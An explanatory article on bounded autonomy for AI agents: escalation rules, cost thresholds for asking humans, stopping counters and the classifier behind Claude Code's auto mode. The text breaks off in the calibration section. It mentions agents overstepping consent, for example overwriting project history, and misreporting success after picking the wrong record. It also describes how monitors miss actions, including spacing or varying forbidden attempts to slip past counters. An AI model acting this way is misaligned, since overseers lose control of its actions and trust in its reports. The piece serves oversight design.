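# Bounded autonomy for AI agents: when an agent must stop and hand over to a human, and what can be guaranteed

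## What does it mean to bound an AI agent's autonomy?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools or machinery to take many steps towards a goal someone has set. Its autonomy is bounded when it may act freely only until a stated condition requires it to stop and pass the decision to a human or another authority. Engineers call this handover escalation. Conditions that require escalation include doubt the agent cannot resolve, disagreement between several judges of an action, and a missed deadline. In the 1970s, researchers on remote-controlled undersea vehicles were already working out how to divide decisions between an operator and a computer.

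Definitions of an agent vary, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) found autonomy in all seven of the computer science definitions they compared in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They take autonomy to mean the capacity to act without external direction or control. A bound on autonomy restores some of that external control at points the designer chooses in advance.

A rule for refusing bad requests can be enough for a chatbot, because a person decides what to do with its answers and a refusal changes nothing. An agent often receives a good request and runs into trouble partway through, after it has already changed things. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes streams of small actions that each carry little risk but can together do severe harm. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production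 AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives a security example in which individually permitted steps add up to data theft. Refusing partway through a task leaves it half done, so a rule for stopping has to settle which action waits, what state the system stays in meanwhile, and who takes over.

A person could instead approve every action, but Baum and colleagues reject this because it can return the work to the person who delegated it. In their example, an agent handles dozens of items of a researcher's correspondence an hour, and she would have to review each one. Some coding tools do offer approval of every action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists Claude Code's default mode and Gemini CLI's restricted mode as examples. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore goes too far in calling such approval impossible by construction when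 an agent works through a long task. The better objection is that people who must approve many actions begin to approve without looking, a decline the same paper also describes.

### Escalation, refusal, shutdown and review

Escalation suspends an action and passes the decision to someone else, usually so that work can continue afterwards. When a system refuses, it declines the task and no one else takes over the decision. Abstention is narrower than refusal, since the system only withholds an answer it is unsure of, and again no one else has a duty to supply it. Shutdown ends the whole run, whether or not any particular action was in doubt.

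A human examines the agent's work in both escalation and after-the-fact review, but after-the-fact review comes too late to stop an action. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, draw the line at the moment an output takes effect. A manager who reads a batch of proposed deletions before the system carries them out can stop any of them, even if the reading takes a day, whereas one who reads the log the next day can only change how the agent behaves in future. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) makes the parallel point that automated checks run on the finished record of a task are useful for auditing but cannot prevent harm during the task.

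A system that intercepts an action can do more than allow or block it. Tallam lists six other interruptions. The system can pause the agent, escalate to a human, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the details of the action, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back an effect that has already occurred. Only escalation brings in a new decision-maker, so it is the only one that depends on a person being available.

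### The five parts of an escalation rule

Suppose a company's sales manager tells an agent to clean up the customer database: merge duplicates, correct malformed addresses and delete former customers. The agent works through several thousand records without difficulty. Then it reaches 300 that look inactive, with no orders for six years, but each lists the finance department as its owner, and a few contain a note about an unsettled dispute. The sales manager may not have had the authority to order their deletion. An escalation rule for this case needs a trigger, a hold, a reviewer, a deadline and a default.

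The trigger is the condition that forces the escalation. Here it could be a fact about the record, namely that it belongs to a department other than the one that set the task. It could also be persistent uncertainty, meaning doubt that remains after a set number of attempts to resolve it. For instance, the agent may have searched the company's retention policy twice and still be unable to tell whether the records can be deleted. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software built around language models, lists sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence as typical triggers.

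A narrow hold suspends only the 300 deletions and lets the agent keep merging duplicates elsewhere, though a later merge might touch one of the suspended records. A wide hold stops the whole run. Either way, the system should wait in a safe state, where it can stay without causing further harm. Leaving a record undeleted overnight will normally do no harm. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) describes a working hold in a customer-management application. The software puts the proposed actions in a pending list tied to the conversation that produced them, so an approval given in another conversation cannot release them. The user sees each action and can confirm them all, remove one, or cancel them all.

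The reviewer is the person or system that receives the decision. Here, the question should go to whoever is responsible for finance's records, and that person needs to see the dispute notes as well as the list of names. The sales manager is the easiest person to reach but the wrong reviewer, because the doubt is about the sales manager's own authority.

The deadline is the longest time the system waits for an answer, say four hours, and the default is what it does if none comes. The system can fail closed, leaving the records alone and reporting them as unresolved, or it can fail open and delete them. Failing closed is the natural choice for a deletion that nobody can undo, but the choice is harder for other tasks. Designers seem to give the deadline and the default less thought than the rest. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* sorts existing approval mechanisms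 along six dimensions: what the user approves, at what granularity, what triggers the request, which responses the user can give, how the design limits fatigue, and how much information it shows. None of the six covers the deadline or the default.

### Approval before action, and veto during a countdown

Writers on oversight distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop, but the terms are loose. Baum and Laux define them by cause and effect. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce its decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process produces a decision by default that the person can prevent or change. One person can hold both positions in the same system. In their example, a car must get the driver's confirmation before it changes lanes, but it chooses routes itself and lets the driver override them. The database agent would work the same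 way, merging duplicates on its own but waiting for a person to confirm before it deletes finance's records.

An older scale, with ten levels of automation, marks the same boundary. It comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which studied how an operator and a computer could share the work of a remote-controlled underwater vehicle. The table paraphrases the condensed version reproduced in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011).

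| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the human |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the human approves |
| 4 | Suggests one course of action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
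| 2 | Offers the full set of options |
| 1 | Gives no help; the human decides and does everything |

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the human doesn't respond. At level 5, the agent proposes to delete the 300 records, and if the finance officer is at lunch, the records stay. At level 6, the agent announces that it will delete them in thirty minutes unless someone objects, and if the officer is at lunch, the records are deleted. Baum and Laux argue that this is a change in kind, which the scale treats as just another step. The default in an escalation rule determines which level applies, so a request for approval that lets the action proceed when the deadline passes is a level 6 arrangement, even if the message on the screen asks for permission.

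The wording of level 6 has also changed. In the 1978 version, as Johnson and colleagues quote it, the computer "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it". The condensed version allows the human only a restricted time to veto, so a ten-second window would qualify. Johnson and colleagues point out that the original wording assumes the human is following the computer's activity as it happens, but that the table includes no function for stopping the computer.

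They also object that the scale mixes decisions with actions, and that its numbered levels imply a steady rise in autonomy that may not exist. A machine that filters the options before a human chooses among them, for example, may have more power than its low level suggests. The title of the original table limited the scale to "a single elemental decisive step", but later users dropped that limit. It is worth restoring for agents, so that each kind of action the database agent takes gets its own level, rather than the whole agent being placed at level 5 or level 7.

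Newer scales classify the whole agent by what its user does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels. At the fourth, the user is an approver, and the agent involves them only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or meets a condition the user specified. Bounded autonomy as defined here fits that level best. The paper's open questions about this level include how to detect consequential actions that the user did not think to specify, and how to keep approvals from becoming meaningless.

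### Who judges the trigger

The agent's own model can judge whether the condition for stopping holds, and stop and ask when it does. Alternatively, software outside the agent can act as a gate that every consequential action must pass before it takes effect. *VReAct* (2026), a design for checking the work of language-model agents, requires that a separate component judge the work and that the controlling program enforce the verdict, so the model cannot ignore it. In Tallam's architecture, the gate should also fail closed, which means an action goes ahead only if every relevant layer of enforcement explicitly allows it.

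Tallam says explicitly that such a gate governs the agent's actions and does not change the model's behaviour. This is attractive because a check that compares the owner field with a list of permissions gives the same result regardless of the model's reasoning or any misleading text the model has read. But the check can test only what someone has entered in a field or written into a rule. If finance never filled in the owner field, the gate allows the deletion, even though a model that had read the note about the dispute might have stopped.

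Sohail and Haider's experiment shows both sides of this on a small scale. They use "bounded autonomy" more broadly than the sense above, to mean a set of constraints in which human approval is optional. They ran 25 scenarios on a staging copy of the customer-management application, with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and now old model, choosing the actions. One condition kept every constraint active, and the other switched off three: the filter that hides actions the user has no permission for, input validation, and the wait for human confirmation. With every constraint active, the system completed 23 of the 25 tasks and made no unsafe changes. With those three off, it completed 17 and made two unsafe changes: it attached a note to the wrong client and applied incorrect data to a misidentified one.

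In one scenario, a user asked to update John's phone number when the database held three clients called John. With the constraints on, the software listed all three and waited for the user to choose. With the constraints off, the model picked the wrong John and reported success. The application's own permission checks stayed active in both conditions, and they stopped three unauthorised actions that had got through because the filter was missing. They could not prevent the mistake with John because the user was allowed to edit all three records and the request was well formed. The constrained system asked for clarification in only three of four ambiguous cases, because detecting ambiguity depended partly on the model's output.

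The gap in completed tasks is harder to interpret. Judging by the results for each scenario type, seven of the eight tasks that the unconstrained system failed involved either ambiguous names or several linked steps. Sohail and Haider credit human confirmation for the success of the multi-step tasks, but the version without it sent its actions in rapid succession, so a fixed delay without a human might have worked as well. They also switched off all three constraints together, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of them. They ran each scenario once per condition, in a single application that they had built their own software into, and deliberately chose more failure-prone tasks than ordinary use would bring. They argue that repeating the runs would add nothing for constraints enforced by code, which is fair if the code is correct. That argument doesn't apply to detecting ambiguity,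 where four cases are too few to estimate the detection rate reliably. With the constraints on, 8 of the 25 tasks needed a human to step in, and a routine action took about 6 seconds instead of 4.5.

### Two kinds of promise

Computer scientists distinguish two kinds of claim about how a program behaves over time. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) informally describes a safety property as the claim that some "bad thing" does not happen during execution. A liveness property is the claim that some good thing eventually does happen. Formally, an execution is an infinite sequence of states, and a property *P* is the set of executions it allows. *P* is a safety property if every execution outside *P* has a finite opening stretch that cannot be continued into an execution in *P*. *P* is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch can be continued into an execution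 in *P*. The paper shows how to split a property into a safety part and a liveness part that are together equivalent to the original.

"Never delete finance's records without approval" is a safety property. If the agent breaks this rule, a specific line in the log records the violation, and nothing later can undo it. "A human always gets to decide" is a liveness property if it means that every question the agent raises eventually receives a human answer. A week without an answer does not violate it, because the answer may still come.

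The difference between safety and liveness properties affects what a designer can promise. A gate can enforce the ban on unapproved deletions by itself, because it only has to block them. The newsletter Computer Things notes that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, and an agent that froze at its first record would never delete anything without approval. To prove a safety property, one finds an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. To prove a liveness property, one typically finds a quantity that shrinks with each step and cannot shrink forever, so the required event must eventually happen. The gate's code can supply the invariant, but it cannot supply a quantity that shrinks while a finance officer ignores a message.

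With a deadline, the promise that a human will decide becomes a safety property, because if four hours pass without an answer, the log shows the breach. The gate still cannot enforce "a human decides within four hours", because it cannot make the human answer. It can enforce the weaker guarantee that within four hours of the question, either a human has decided or the default has taken effect. This is a bounded response, the property that whenever one event happens, another follows within a fixed time. It requires only that the clock and the gate keep working, so it can hold on every run even if no human ever answers.

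## How should a rule decide that an agent must stop?

A gate can guarantee what happens within four hours of a question, but the agent also needs a rule for when to ask. The simplest rule weighs the burden of asking against the loss that asking would probably prevent. This requires an estimate of how likely the agent is to be wrong. A single estimate can be noisy, so working systems also count how often trouble recurs before they interrupt anyone.

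### Comparing the cost of asking with the cost of a mistake

Suppose the database agent is about to delete a record. Let *p* be the probability that the deletion is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong deletion goes through, *c* the cost of asking a reviewer, and *q* the probability that the reviewer lets a wrong deletion through. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, the company pays *c* every time and still suffers the loss whenever the deletion is wrong and the reviewer misses it, so the expected cost is *c* + *pqL*. Asking is cheaper when

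*p*(1 − *q*)*L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / ((1 − *q*)*L*).

Suppose a mistake would lose $10,000 and asking a human costs $20, perhaps a quarter of an hour of a finance officer's time. With a perfect reviewer, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 0.2%, or one in 500. Real reviewers can be much worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that catch rate, the threshold rises to about 1.5%, or one in 68.

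A weak reviewer therefore justifies asking fewer questions, but that is at least as much a reason to improve review as to give the agent more autonomy. If the chance of a mistake is 1%, the average cost is $100 when the agent acts alone, about $106 when it asks the weak reviewer, and $20 when it asks a perfect one.

The rule leaves out wrongful rejections. A reviewer who blocks a correct deletion causes delay or work that someone must redo. If the reviewer rejects correct actions with probability *r*, and each such rejection costs *W*, asking is worthwhile only when *p*(1 − *q*)*L* exceeds *c* + (1 − *p*)*rW*. If *r* is 5% and *W* is $200, the threshold rises from 0.2% to 0.3% for a reviewer who never misses a bad action, and from 1.5% to 2.2% for the weak reviewer.

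Wrongful rejection matters more when a gate cannot refer a case to a human and must accept or reject it by itself. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), which concerns language models that review code, gives the standard rule for that case. If accepting a faulty patch is ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, the gate should reject any patch whose chance of being faulty exceeds 1/11, or about 9.1%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The paper adds that a change in the severity of the errors should change the threshold but not the estimated probability. A model that also raises its probability estimate when told that mistakes are serious counts their severity twice.

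*CATWAY* (2026) is a rule for deciding whether a robot should execute an instruction, ask a person about it or refuse it. In its simplest form, the rule sets two thresholds on the probability that the instruction is clear. The robot executes above the upper threshold, refuses below the lower one, and asks in between, where a person's answer could change what happens.

Some reviewers redo the work instead of approving or blocking it, so the rule for handing over must account for the reviewer's own mistakes. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) analyses a small language model that can hand a half-finished answer to a larger one, which may then make a mistake where the small model would have been right. Ignoring the computing needed to finish the answer, the small model should hand over only when its chance of being right is below the larger model's chance minus *c*/*L*. If the larger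 model is right 95% of the time, and the costs are again $20 and $10,000, the small model should hand over only when its chance of error exceeds 5.2%.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

The cost rule descends from the reject option in pattern recognition. In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed a classifier that may decline to classify an input. If an error costs 1 and declining costs *d*, the classifier should decline whenever its most likely answer has a probability of error above *d*. The rule above reduces to Chow's when the reviewer is perfect and *d* is *c*/*L*. In Chow's model, the fixed cost *d* represents everything that happens after the classifier declines, and there is no reviewer.

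Learning to defer takes the human reviewer into account when deciding whether to hand over a case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) traces the joint training of a predictor and a deferral rule to Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri in 2016, and credits Madras and colleagues with first including the human expert's decisions in the cost, in 2018. Mozannar and Sontag developed the approach further in 2020. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes abstention as a special case of deferral, with one expert and a constant cost.

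This makes *q* depend on the case. A finance officer may spot a disputed record at once but be no better than the agent at telling whether two customers named Chen are the same person. A rule based only on the agent's doubt would send the officer both questions, while one trained to predict where the officer does better would send only the first and might send the second to someone else.

Much recent work also treats the cost of asking as variable. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models a language model that can send queries to a shared queue for human experts. A query should go to the experts when the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the marginal cost of deferral, which includes the delay the query causes for later ones. Suppose each waiting question costs $1 an hour, and the finance officer has an even chance of clearing one question in any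 hour. Under the paper's formula for clearing a queue, a question that joins five others adds $12 in waiting costs even if no more arrive. This raises the cost of asking from $20 to $32, and the threshold for a perfect reviewer from 0.2% to 0.32%.

Saketos and colleagues also identify a problem for any system that adjusts its threshold from experience. Only the expert's review reveals whether the model's answer was right, so the system gets no feedback on the answers it accepts without review. If early luck makes the model look reliable, the system stops requesting reviews and no longer collects the evidence that would correct the impression. Their algorithm avoids this by using a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come back, so it requests more reviews at first. The analysis assumes that experts are always right, which is hard to accept for people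 approving commands, given the 13.6% figure.

Besides causing queues, asking more questions increases *q*, because overloaded reviewers begin to approve without looking. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also raises this risk. A threshold calculated for an attentive reviewer may therefore produce so many questions that the reviewer stops paying attention.

A designer who can't quantify the burden of an interruption can set a quota instead. *ReDAct* (2026), a system in which a small model hands difficult steps to a large one, used 100 trial episodes to set its threshold so that the small model would call the large one about five times per episode. A quota makes the reviewer's workload predictable, but it also implies a level of risk that justifies an interruption, which nobody has examined. If tasks become more dangerous while the quota stays the same, more risky steps go ahead without review.

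All these rules need a usable value of *p*. If an agent puts its chance of error at 0.1% when the true figure is 5%, it will never ask, however carefully someone has worked out the losses. Shaikh proves a bound on an escalation rule's excess loss in terms of the error in its probability estimates, and concludes that better estimates matter more than a cleverer decision rule. Statistical methods can set a threshold with some guarantee, but they rely on their own assumptions.

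### Actions that cannot be undone

Reversibility affects the rule by changing *L*, the loss from an error. If the company can restore a deleted record from a backup for $50, and nobody needs the record in the meantime, the loss is $50. Asking a human, which costs $20, is then worthwhile only if the chance of error is above 40%. Without a backup, the loss may be $10,000 and the threshold 0.2%. If the record is evidence in a lawsuit worth $1 million, the threshold falls to 0.002%, or one in 50,000.

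The calculation stops being useful when the threshold is an error rate as low as one in 50,000. To show with 95% confidence that an agent's error rate is below that, a tester would need about 150,000 trials without an error. Few designers have such data for the exact kind of action in question, so requiring the agent to always ask is often more defensible than setting a very low threshold. The agent will ask some unnecessary questions, but the rule won't depend on an estimate that nobody can check.

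A gate can also combine the cost comparison with a cap on the chance of serious harm. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which concerns agents that act on stored information, lets an action proceed only if its expected loss exceeds neither the cost of abstaining nor a fixed limit, and the probability of a loss above that limit is small enough. Suppose an action has a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $10,000, and asking a human costs $20. The expected loss is $10, so the cost comparison alone would let the action proceed. A cap that allows at most a one-in-2,000 chance of losing more than $100 would stop it.

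Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, build a threshold that rises with severity into what they call a delegation envelope, the set of actions an agent may take without further approval. An action has to satisfy four conditions: it is what the user asked for, it rests on acceptable evidence, it follows a permitted method, and the agent has the authority to do it. Since software often has to infer these from ordinary language, the envelope uses a probability. Action *a* is inside when

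Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(*R*(*a*)),

where *R*(*a*) is the severity of the action and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. Requiring all four conditions at once is stricter than it may look. If each holds with 99% probability, independently of the others, all four hold with only 96%.

In one example, an agent rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone on a domestic trip in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than 200. It must escalate an international trip, a visa problem or a larger increase. Within its limits, it can place a hold on a fare and draft a message to the traveller. The hold is the safe state while someone decides, and the agent releases it if the escalation fails. It needs approval to buy a ticket outside those limits.

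Armesto and Kolb present this as a concept and a research agenda and don't specify α, but the cost rule can be used to set it. If the reviewer is perfect and a question costs $20, α is 1 − 20/*L*, which is 80% for a $100 loss and 99.8% for a $10,000 loss. However, the cost rule uses the probability that the action is wrong, while the envelope uses the probability that it is authorised. Deleting finance's records might be the correct decision and still fall outside the envelope, because the sales manager had no right to order it.

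Deployed tools combine unconditional requirements with probabilistic checks. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, no mode of its coding agent, Claude Code, automatically approves certain actions, including deleting the computer's root directory or the user's home directory with the standard delete commands. *permission modes*, a later version of the documentation, warns that the check for these commands can miss some of them and that other commands can delete the same directories.

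### Telling persistent trouble from passing doubt

A threshold on *p* treats each moment separately, but doubt often clears up if the agent continues. A failed search may succeed on the second try. Shaikh shows that the option to wait has value because one more step may settle the question without a handover. Under the best rule, the agent therefore continues in some cases where it would hand over if the choice were now or never. The underlying mathematics goes back to Abraham Wald's sequential tests of the 1940s, which keep collecting evidence until it points clearly enough one way.

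A rule can use the same comparison of costs to set how many failed attempts to allow. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies an agent that lacks a piece of information and can either search old records or ask a person. In one example, there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The first search therefore has a 30% chance of success. That chance falls to 21% after one failure and 8% after three, because each failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the answer.

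How long the agent should keep searching before it asks then depends on how much weight is given to interrupting the person. If a period of delay has a weight of 1 and a search has a weight of 0.1, the agent should ask at once when an interruption has a weight of up to 1.5. It should ask after one failed search when that weight is 3, after three when it is 8, and after six when it is 60, so no single number of attempts is right for every task. Wang and colleagues also show that an agent with other useful work may do better to ask sooner, since it can carry on while the person answers. Holding only the doubtful deletions likewise reduces the delay from asking early, because the agent can continue with the rest. In their model, a successful search always returns the correct answer, so the model gives no protection against an agent that finds an outdated retention policy and believes it.

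Most systems use simpler rules. The table compares four of them under a simple model, in which an automatic check passes or fails each of the agent's steps and the results are independent. In this model, 10% of checks fail by chance when nothing is wrong, and 50% fail when the agent is in trouble. The last column shows what happens if failures and passes alternate, starting with a failure.

| Rule for stopping | Average checks before a false alarm | Average checks to detect real trouble | Alternating failures and passes |
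|---|---|---|---|
| 3 failures in a row | 1,110 | 14 | Never stops |
| 20 failures in total | 200 | 40 | Stops at check 39 |
| Budget of 100 checks | 100 | 100 | Stops at check 100 |
| Running sum (CUSUM), threshold 4 | About 320 | About 8 | Stops at check 7 |

A limit on consecutive failures rarely stops a sound run, and it quickly stops an agent that is completely stuck. But each success resets the count, so an agent that fails every other step can continue forever. A limit on total failures eventually stops that agent, but it also stops any run that goes on long enough, because harmless failures accumulate.

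A budget of time or money works without measuring the agent's doubt. It limits how long trouble can last, and a clock or spending meter can enforce it even if every other check is broken. But it doesn't distinguish a stuck agent from one with a large task. A company that expects the database clean-up to take three hours might set the limit at six, which avoids most false alarms but also lets a stuck agent waste six hours.

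CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, comes from work by E. S. Page in 1954. It adds up evidence of trouble and lets evidence of normal operation cancel it. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) states the procedure as follows. The sum starts at zero, *S*₀ = 0, and after each observation

*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *Z*ᵢ),

where *Z*ᵢ is the logarithm of how many times likelier the observation is after a change than before it. The alarm sounds when the sum reaches a threshold *h*. That paper uses CUSUM to detect when a model's reasoning turns from uncertain to confident, and an escalation rule can use it to detect the opposite change.

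In the table's model, a check is five times as likely to fail in real trouble as in normal operation, so each failure adds ln 5, or about 1.61, to the sum. Each pass subtracts about 0.59, but the sum can't fall below zero. Three failures in a row bring the sum to 4.83 and trigger the alarm. Three passes erase the effect of an isolated failure. If failures and passes alternate, each pair adds about 1.02, and the alarm sounds on the seventh check. If only every tenth check fails, the alarm never sounds.

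A higher *h* gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. For a given rate of false alarms, there is a minimum delay for any detector, and CUSUM approaches it as false alarms become rarer (*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, 2026). This result assumes that the designer knows how observations behave both before and after the change. For an agent, the designer usually has to guess how they behave afterward, because agents can fail in many ways. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM to agents that use software tools, with a separate measure of surprise for each of several signals.

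Independence is the weakest assumption in the table. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) models incidents that trigger further incidents, so they cluster. A recent incident then makes another more likely, and a rule for taking back control should consider the history as well as the latest event. False alarms can cluster too. If the cause of one harmless failure persists until the next check, three failures in a row will be much more common than the table indicates.

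### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode in Claude Code combines a probabilistic check with two counters. The check is a second AI model, called the classifier, which replaces most requests for the user's approval by deciding whether an action may run. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026.

Many actions skip the classifier because they change nothing or can be reversed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers at launch. Operations that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse through version control. Everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to the classifier.

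The classifier first gives a single yes-or-no answer, under an instruction to lean towards blocking. If it flags the action, it examines the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hostile instructions.

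Anthropic published error rates for both stages. Misses are dangerous actions that the classifier let through.

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real cases of the agent overreaching | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage only reviews actions that the first has flagged, so it can cancel a block but never add one. It removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified what the user had consented to. For instance, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

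The 0.4% comes from 10,000 actions, but all by employees of one company. The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since changed both the classifier and the model behind it. Auto mode missed 11% of the planted commands in the August 2026 experiment. Its miss rate on an outside team's simulated attacks fell from 12% to 7% after changes prompted by those attacks. None of these later figures measures the same thing as the 17%, so they don't show how far that rate has fallen.

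Most blocks can be false alarms even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 10,000 actions, the classifier would stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones, so five blocks in six would be false alarms. Sending every block to the user would bring back many of the interruptions that auto mode is meant to remove.

The classifier therefore returns the denial to the agent, with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way rather than work around the block. A false alarm usually leads to one extra attempt. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, the automatic reviewer examined 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials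 and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

If the classifier denies three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Any allowed action resets the consecutive count, but the session total resets only when it reaches 20.

Each counter covers a weakness in the other. With only the consecutive count, an agent could alternate between a forbidden command and a harmless one indefinitely, because each harmless command would reset the count to zero. With only the total, an agent stuck on one forbidden step would make 20 attempts before anyone was alerted. Lowering the total to three would fix that, but if 0.4% of harmless actions are blocked by mistake, those blocks alone would then interrupt the user about every 750 actions, compared with about every 5,000 under a limit of 20.

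Consecutive false alarms are unlikely to be independent, because a retry is usually a variation on the action that the classifier has just blocked. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. If it has no information that a storage server belongs to the user's company, it will probably block the second attempt to use that server for the same reason as the first. The chance that three false alarms in a row will interrupt the user is therefore probably higher than the one in 16 million that would result if each decision had an independent 0.4% chance of being a false alarm.

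If a first attempt has a 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, the next has a 50% chance after one false alarm, and a third has a 70% chance after two, then the probability of three false alarms in a row is 0.4% × 50% × 70% = 0.14%, or about one in 700. That is more than 20,000 times the probability if the attempts were independent. For certain network requests, Claude Code stores the classifier's refusal and reuses it for the same destination until the end of the turn in an interactive session, or the end of the run in an unattended one. During that time, a false alarm on the first attempt also blocks every retry to that destination, so three blocks in a row are as likely as one.

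Retries also make it more likely that the classifier will miss a dangerous action. If an agent makes three different dangerous attempts, and the classifier has an independent 17% chance of missing each, there is a 43% chance that at least one gets through before the consecutive counter stops the session. The chance is lower if the misses are correlated, since a classifier that recognises the first attempt will probably recognise a close variation. The published 17% applies to single actions, so it doesn't measure how often a persistent agent would eventually succeed.

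Codex has a similar stopping rule, but it counts only recent denials, so a long run doesn't trigger it merely by being long. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three consecutive denials, or after ten among the last 50 reviews. At the rate in the snapshot, 50 reviews would produce about half a denial on average, so ten would be a strong sign of trouble. However, an agent that spaces its forbidden attempts far enough apart will never trigger this rule, whereas a limit on total denials in a session would eventually stop it.

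A counter can trigger a handover only if someone is there to receive it. When auto mode launched, Claude Code ended the process if a run with no user interface reached either limit. Anthropic has since changed this so that Claude keeps working in an unattended run with no channel for approval requests, though the blocked action still doesn't take effect.

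## Do AI agents recognise when they should stop?

The cost rule needs an estimate of how likely the agent is to be wrong, and a failure counter needs a way to detect failures. A check outside the agent, such as auto mode's classifier, can supply both, but using the agent's own language model takes the least extra computation. Language models provide some usable signals of uncertainty. In recent tests, however, agents often carried on when they should have asked, and they did worst when nobody had told them what was off limits.

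### Four ways to read a model's uncertainty

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software can average the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, or compute the entropy at each step, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. This takes almost no extra computation if the developer provides access to the probabilities. But it measures how predictable the wording is, not how likely the claim is to be true. If there are five equally good ways to write that a record is inactive, the probability is split among them, which looks like uncertainty even if the conclusion is clear. And once an agent has settled on the wrong John, every token of the command that changes his phone number may have a probability near 1.

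Stated confidence is a percentage that the model gives when asked. It works with any model and concerns the claim itself, but the percentage is also generated text, and ordinary training may not reward the model for making it accurate. Some training methods do, and *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one as a baseline. This method rewards a correct answer and subtracts (*y* − *q*)², where *q* is the stated confidence as a fraction and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* = *p*. The model therefore loses reward on average if it overstates or understates its confidence.

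A third method asks the same question several times and measures how far the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, first groups the answers by meaning and then computes

*H* = −Σ *p*(*m*) log₂ *p*(*m*),

where *p*(*m*) is the share of answers with meaning *m*. Suppose the database agent answers ten times whether the retention policy allows a deletion. Six answers amount to yes, three to no, and one to "only after seven years". The semantic entropy is about 1.3 bits. If all ten had meant yes in different words, it would be zero, whereas a count of exact wordings would give 3.3 bits, the maximum for ten answers. The method fails when the model makes the same mistake every time, for instance because it learned an outdated policy. (Comparing different models is a separate method, with its own blind spots.) It also multiplies the computing cost, and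 Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, consider it impractical at every step of a long task.

The fourth method is a probe, a small statistical model that uses the numbers a language model computes internally to predict something, such as whether an answer is wrong. Probes can detect doubt that the language model doesn't express in its text. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that models trained to reason step by step internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. A probe requires access to the model's internals, which many companies don't give their customers, and a set of past successes and failures to learn from. It may miss a failure unlike any in that set.

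### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right or wrong. If it gives each deletion in a group a 10% chance of being an error, 10% of that group should be errors. Suppose the agent rates 1,000 deletions as follows:

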